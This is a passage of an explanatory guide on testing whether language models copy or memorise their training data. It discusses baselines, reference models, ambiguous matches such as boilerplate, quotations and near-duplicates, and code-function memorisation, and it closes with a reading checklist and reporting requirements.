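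A model can fail this test without copying. Language models tend to choose probable words and common subjects, so their text is naturally close to more of the corpus. Longer answers can also raise the cosine similarity, as Liu and Shu found for Reddit comments. Conversely, a model can copy and still pass. ScratchGAN's garbled sentences had fewer long matches than real news, and a model that writes unusual nonsense around a few copied sentences could have a typical score well below the human one.

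To reduce this problem, the tester can give the model the opening of each held-out document and compare its continuation with the human author's, so that both have the same subject and format, and cut both to the same length. The tester can also search a second corpus of the same size and kind that the model did not train on, such as text published after its cutoff. If the model's outputs are also closer to this corpus than human text is, predictable writing explains at least part of the gap, and only the extra closeness to the training corpus is evidence of copying or memorisation. The same reasoning applies to the share of outputs closer to the training half, where each output acts as its own control for style.

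A second model can also serve as the baseline. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives the same task to a target model and to a reference model that did not train on the target data. It counts a training function as memorised only if the target model reproduces it nearly verbatim and the reference model does not. In a nearest-neighbour test, the reference model's outputs could replace human text as controls, which would remove much of the difference in style between the controls and the text being tested.

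The reference model can also be contaminated, because most large models learn from overlapping web text. On one dataset of filtered and rewritten Python code, the reference model also often matched the training data. Either it had trained on nearly identical code from another source, or the code was boilerplate that any competent model would predict.

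## Matches that can be read in two ways

Some pairs of output and training text stay ambiguous even after a person has read both, because the model could have produced the match with or without copying. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) found several kinds of ambiguous match in one small test. Their model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, mostly in 34 European languages. They took 965 documents from the last part of its training data, gave the model the first half of each, and compared its continuation with the second half. One of their scores, ChrF++, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap between two texts in sequences of characters and words.

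Most continuations differed clearly from the originals, but 51 scored above 45.

| Documents above 45 | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with their translations | 23 | The prompt held the same content in another language |
| Code | 13 | Programming languages leave little choice of wording |
| Mathematics | 6 | Formulas and set phrases |
| Ordinary text | 9 | A medical text that recurs in the corpus, page headers, and short texts on the same subject |

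The Estonian medical text scored 47, just above the threshold. The model was trained on it several times and may well have memorised parts of it, while the short texts probably just shared a subject with their continuations. Other checks can distinguish memorisation from a shared subject when the score can't.

### Stock phrases and short replies

A reply such as "Thank you!" gets the worst possible scores because all its n-grams are in the corpus, its longest match is the whole reply, and its cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour is 1. But a polite person could write the same thing without copying it, and short matches also occur in held-out human text. Longer set phrases have the same problem. If a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", it may be reproducing a crime report, or it may only have learned that English speakers often use this name as a placeholder.

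The tester can check whether the phrase is probable only after the words that precede it in the corpus, or after many other openings too. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* defines a score for this:

score = P(s | p) / P(s)

The score is P(s | p) / P(s), where s is the phrase and p is the text before it in the corpus. P(s | p) is the probability that the model gives the phrase after that text, and P(s) is its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. If a phrase has a probability of 0.3 after its own opening and an average of 0.1 elsewhere, the score is 3 and the phrase is common. If the average is 0.0001, the score is 3,000, and the model has learned to associate the phrase with this opening.

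The study applied the score to the open models LLaMA and OPT, using 5,000 random openings. Among the passages that the largest models were likely to complete correctly, 55–90% had endings that were common in this sense, and the share was highest when the ending was a name. Even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% had common endings.

These percentages depend on the cut-off, which the team set to the average score of some easily predicted text, so the false-positive rate is unknown. To test the method, the team retrained a small GPT-2 model without each of 50 passages in turn. A passage's score correlated fairly well (0.71) with the difference that training on it had made, but the scores levelled off for the most strongly memorised passages, perhaps because the model had become more likely to write their endings after any opening. The method needs the model's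 token probabilities, and the team tested it only on base models, since random web pages are a poor stand-in for what a chat model normally sees.

### Licences, templates and other boilerplate

Boilerplate can produce matches that are hundreds of tokens long and occur thousands of times in the corpus. Most of the matches Barmina and colleagues found when models wrote without a prompt were boilerplate. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers gave OLMo 2 1B the first 25 tokens of training documents and found many cases, especially licences, where it wrote exactly the next 25.

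A reproduced licence is copying in the sense used here, and it is also good evidence of memorisation, since a model would not produce the wording of a long licence by chance. It is unclear what this implies about the rest of the model's output, because a model that can reproduce a software licence that appeared 45,000 times in its training data may be unable to reproduce any novel.

Whether to count licences therefore depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know how much of a model's output is new should count them. Someone who is worried about private letters or copyrighted prose should list the licences in a separate row, with the number of times each one occurs in the corpus. Deleting them without saying so is the worst option, because readers then can't tell how much the tester deleted or whether the rule also removed other text.

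Many outputs mix boilerplate with other text. The English and French documents that Bergmanis and colleagues flagged came from a web collection that the team had not deduplicated as a whole. The model copied some boilerplate, such as HTML headers, word for word, but then wrote about a different topic. A tester should remove the boilerplate from both the output and its match, then score the remaining text again.

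### Quotations and titles

An essay that quotes a line of Shakespeare and an essay with a sentence lifted from a blog each contain one exact match inside otherwise new text, and their scores can be identical.

Three things help to distinguish a repeated quotation from text copied from a particular document. The output may put the words in quotation marks or name their author. A quotation usually occurs in many unrelated documents, while a sentence from a blog may occur in only one. Finally, if the match ends where the quotation does, the model has repeated the quotation, but if it continues into someone's commentary, the model has copied from a document that contains the quotation, and the commentary is the part to worry about.

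Famous quotations are hard to remove from a model. In the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues, the retrained model could still complete famous quotations, among other sequences.

Matches on titles and official names need less investigation. The name of a government agency or a film has only one correct form, so a match on the name alone is no evidence that the model used any particular document.

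### The same fact in the only natural words

A match can be long because the content leaves little choice of wording. The 23 translation documents in the TildeOpen test are an extreme case. The team had put all the source sentences in the first half of such documents and all the translations in the second, so splitting them in half amounted to asking the model for a translation. A good translation of a plain sentence will share many words with the reference translation even if the model has never seen that reference.

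For prose, shared mistakes and odd details are again the best evidence of copying. Two accounts of the same football match must agree on the score and the scorers, but they need not list the same three spectators or misspell the same name. When there are no such details, the tester needs to compare the output with what other writers produce. If people or models that never saw the training text answer the same prompt in nearly the same words, the similarity is weak evidence of copying.

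### High similarity from a shared subject

Bergmanis and colleagues looked at the flagged Bosnian, Slovak, German and Romanian documents and concluded that the scores came from topical similarity, not verbatim reproduction. The documents were around 75 words long, so the half that the model had to reproduce was under 40 words. An eight-word name of an institution that appears in both the continuation and the original would cover about a fifth of that half.

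The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it on unseen text. They could have given the model the openings of 75-word texts it had never trained on and counted how many continuations scored above 45. A rate similar to that for the training texts would have confirmed that topic and length were responsible.

Embedding searches produce this kind of match far more often, because their scores mostly reflect subject and format. The quickest check is to read further down the list of neighbours. If the top ten are by unrelated authors and all score between 0.84 and 0.86, the output resembles a genre. If one scores 0.97 and the next 0.86, the first deserves a close reading, though texts that fill the same template with different contents can also score that high.

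### Many near-identical sources

Sometimes the model has clearly copied a text, but it is unclear which copy it came from. The Estonian medical text appeared three times in the Estonian part of the corpus and twice in the translation data, and translated versions appeared in other languages. A search would return all the Estonian copies with nearly the same score, and whichever ranked first would look like the source.

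Such repetition is common on the web. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a Portuguese corpus from a web archive with pages from 1997 to 2024. Basic quality filtering left 731 million documents. Keeping one document from each group of near-duplicates reduced these to 148 million, about one in five. Duplication was high because the archive revisited the same sites for years. Most corpora have fewer duplicates, though nearly all have some.

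When an output matches several near-copies in the training data, the tester should report the whole group and its size instead of naming one document. If it matters who wrote the text, the dates of the copies may show which came first, but not which one the model learned from.

### Why a match does not identify the source

Even a unique match shows only that the text is in the corpus and that the model wrote the same words. The model may have learned them from a version with different punctuation, from a translation or from several documents that each contained a part, or it may have predicted them without having seen them. Liu and colleagues deleted sequences from the training data and retrained their model, which could still complete some of them. They searched the corpus for a few of these and found near-duplicates of every one.

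Training a comparison model without the matching text is the only way to settle whether the generator copied it. If the comparison model produces the passage just as often, the generator did not need the text to produce it.

Near-copies complicate tests that compare a model with one trained without the matched text. If a text occurs 50 times in the corpus, removing any one copy changes almost nothing, so a tester who tested each copy separately would wrongly conclude that the model had not learned the text from the corpus. The comparison model must be trained without any of the copies, and the result then applies to the whole group.

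*TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models memorise private data, splits the data into two halves and trains a model on each with the same recipe, instead of training one comparison model per text. Each text is then in the training data of only one model. The difference between the two models, averaged over many random splits, gives the right answer, but a single pair is noisy because the result also depends on the particular split and on chance in the two training runs. The split should also keep near-copies together. If five copies of a text are assigned to the halves at random, all five land in the same half only once in 16 times, and otherwise both models have been trained on the text.

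Researchers usually compare a finished model with an earlier version of it. Savine's (2024) thesis on memorisation in fine-tuned models, *AI Safety*, lists the base model as a natural comparison for a fine-tuned one. This works if the base model had not seen the text.

### No match at all

An output that scores low on both measures may be new, or the search may have missed its source because the source is in another language, the model reworded it, or the tester did not have the part of the corpus that contains it.

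If the corpus is multilingual, the tester can translate suspicious outputs into its main languages and search again. To find reworded copies, searching for the rare names and numbers in an output often works better than searching for its phrases. Savine fine-tuned Llama 2 on medical reports about drug side effects and asked it to complete them. In one set of examples, the completions had n-gram scores from 50% to 100%, although every completion revealed the information in the report. If parts of the corpus are missing, no analysis of the scores will help, and the tester can only report which parts are missing.

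Liu and colleagues showed that a model can learn to reproduce a text from training data in which an n-gram search would not find it. They took a post about tokenization that was too recent for the models to have trained on. They then fine-tuned several models on up to 2,000 copies of it, each with about half of its tokens replaced by random ones. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could then complete the original post word for word. The chance that any of 2,000 such copies contains 50 original tokens in a row is below one in a billion, so a search for 50-token matches would have found nothing.

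This was a deliberate trick, and a corpus assembled in good faith will rarely look like that. But milder versions occur naturally, such as several scans of one book, each with different errors.

### Code that behaves alike but reads differently

Two programs can do the same thing and share almost no text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* measured how often models reproduce a training function's behaviour in different code. The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines from data used late in the training of four open models. Another language model selected those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, which left up to 5,000 per dataset. Each tested model received a function's name and arguments, along with a little of the code before them, and wrote the rest.

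A coding agent then devised ten inputs for each function and ran the original and the model's version on them. The researchers counted two functions as behaving alike if they gave the same results on at least 80% of the inputs. They measured similarity in wording with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of one to four tokens, and counted 0.75 or more as near-verbatim. They counted a function as memorised only if the comparison model, an earlier version not yet trained on the data in question, failed to reproduce it.

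OLMo 3 32B reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions near-verbatim, but the earlier version already reproduced 1.2%. The comparison put the memorised share at 0.5%, so counting matches alone would have given a figure about three times as high. Across all the models and languages, the memorised share ranged from 0.3% to 1.0%.

Running the code showed that, for OLMo 3 32B, 1.0% to 3.4% of functions, depending on the dataset, behaved like the original only in the later model's version and did not match the original's wording. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. In one case, the training function held fixed values for particular cities. The later model's function was structured differently and had a BLEU score of only 0.26, but it agreed with the original on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier model's version agreed on none.

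Text similarity also flagged functions that the execution test did not. About two-thirds of the near-verbatim matches did not behave like the original, often because the shared text was boilerplate or comments.

A generated function that behaves like one in the training data but is worded differently is not a copy by the definition used here, though it can be evidence of memorisation. The strength of that evidence depends on the comparison model. The later version had trained on much more than the functions under test, so it may just have become better at programming. The functions that matched only in behaviour also had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the Python training data, against 14 for functions that matched in neither behaviour nor wording. The researchers take this duplication as a cause of memorisation, but functions with so many near-duplicates are also easier to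 guess. The city values are more convincing than the percentages, because general programming skill would not produce them.

The comparison can also miss memorised functions, because some of the code had already appeared in earlier training.

Running the code took two to five minutes per function. Asking a language model whether two functions are equivalent is faster. The best model found 68% of the equivalent cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Because only about 2% of functions were equivalent cases, roughly four in ten of its flags would be wrong. The flags are therefore better used to choose which functions to run.

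### Hubble, where the right answer is known

In the cases so far, nobody could be certain which texts the model had learned from. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Hubble* by inserting book passages, made-up biographies, test questions and other texts into a web corpus. They chose at random whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies make good controls because only chance separates them from the rest. The team trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Before training, they searched the corpus for existing copies of the texts and removed 7,540 documents, but the search relied on exact runs of words, so reworded versions may have remained.

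One experiment tested whether models learn a sentence's wording or only the fact it states. The researchers took pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as two versions of a news item, and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then checked which version the model rated as more probable. A model that had learned only the fact would rate the inserted version higher about half the time. The models began to favour the inserted version once the training data contained four copies of it.

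A model may prefer a sentence without generating it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to affect the probabilities, but word-for-word continuation differed from the controls only at 16 copies or more. From four copies up to that point, the model had memorised something that a search of its outputs would probably miss. With 500 billion tokens of training data, the same number of copies led to weaker memorisation.

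Standard tests that use a model's probabilities to guess whether it trained on a text did badly on passages that occurred once in the training data. On passages from little-read books, the best of four tests scored 0.545 for the largest model, barely better than guessing (0.5). On passages with 64 copies, three of the four scored 0.996. So when an output matches a document that occurs once in the corpus, the model's probabilities can hardly be used to confirm that it learned from that document.

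A text's presence in the training corpus doesn't show that the model memorised it either. When the team inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. A model can also get a fact right without having memorised the source. Models that had never seen the made-up biographies could often guess a person's nationality from the name.

### An order for reading a suspicious pair

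1. Remove from both texts whatever came from the prompt, then licences, headers and other boilerplate. If nothing else matches, file the pair under boilerplate.
2. Count how often the matched words, and close variants of them, occur in the corpus.
3. Find where the match begins and ends. A match that stops with the quotation or the title is usually harmless.
4. Look for shared details that the subject does not require, such as errors, odd numbers, invented names or the order of a list.
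5. Read the next few neighbours. If unrelated texts score almost as high, the subject or the format probably explains the score.
6. Give the same prompt to a model that did not train on the text or its near-copies, if there is one. For code, run both versions.
7. Record one of four verdicts: copy of a rare text, copy of a widespread text, resemblance without copying, or undecided.

### What a report must state

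- The model version, the prompts, the sampling settings and the number of outputs, with how many the tester removed and why.
- The parts of the training corpus that the search covered, the parts that it did not, and whether any of it was a substitute.
- How the tester cleaned, split and tokenised the texts, and which embedding model they used.
- Every threshold, with its unit, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the scores.
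- The scores of held-out text from the same search, where that text came from, and how the tester checked it for contamination.
- The highest-scoring pairs under each measure, printed in full unless they contain private information, with the number of times each match occurs in the corpus.
- The number of pairs under each verdict, including the undecided ones, who read them, and how often two readers agreed.
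- What any comparison model had trained on, and whether near-copies of the tested texts were in its data.
- The lowest copying rate that a sample of this size could have detected.
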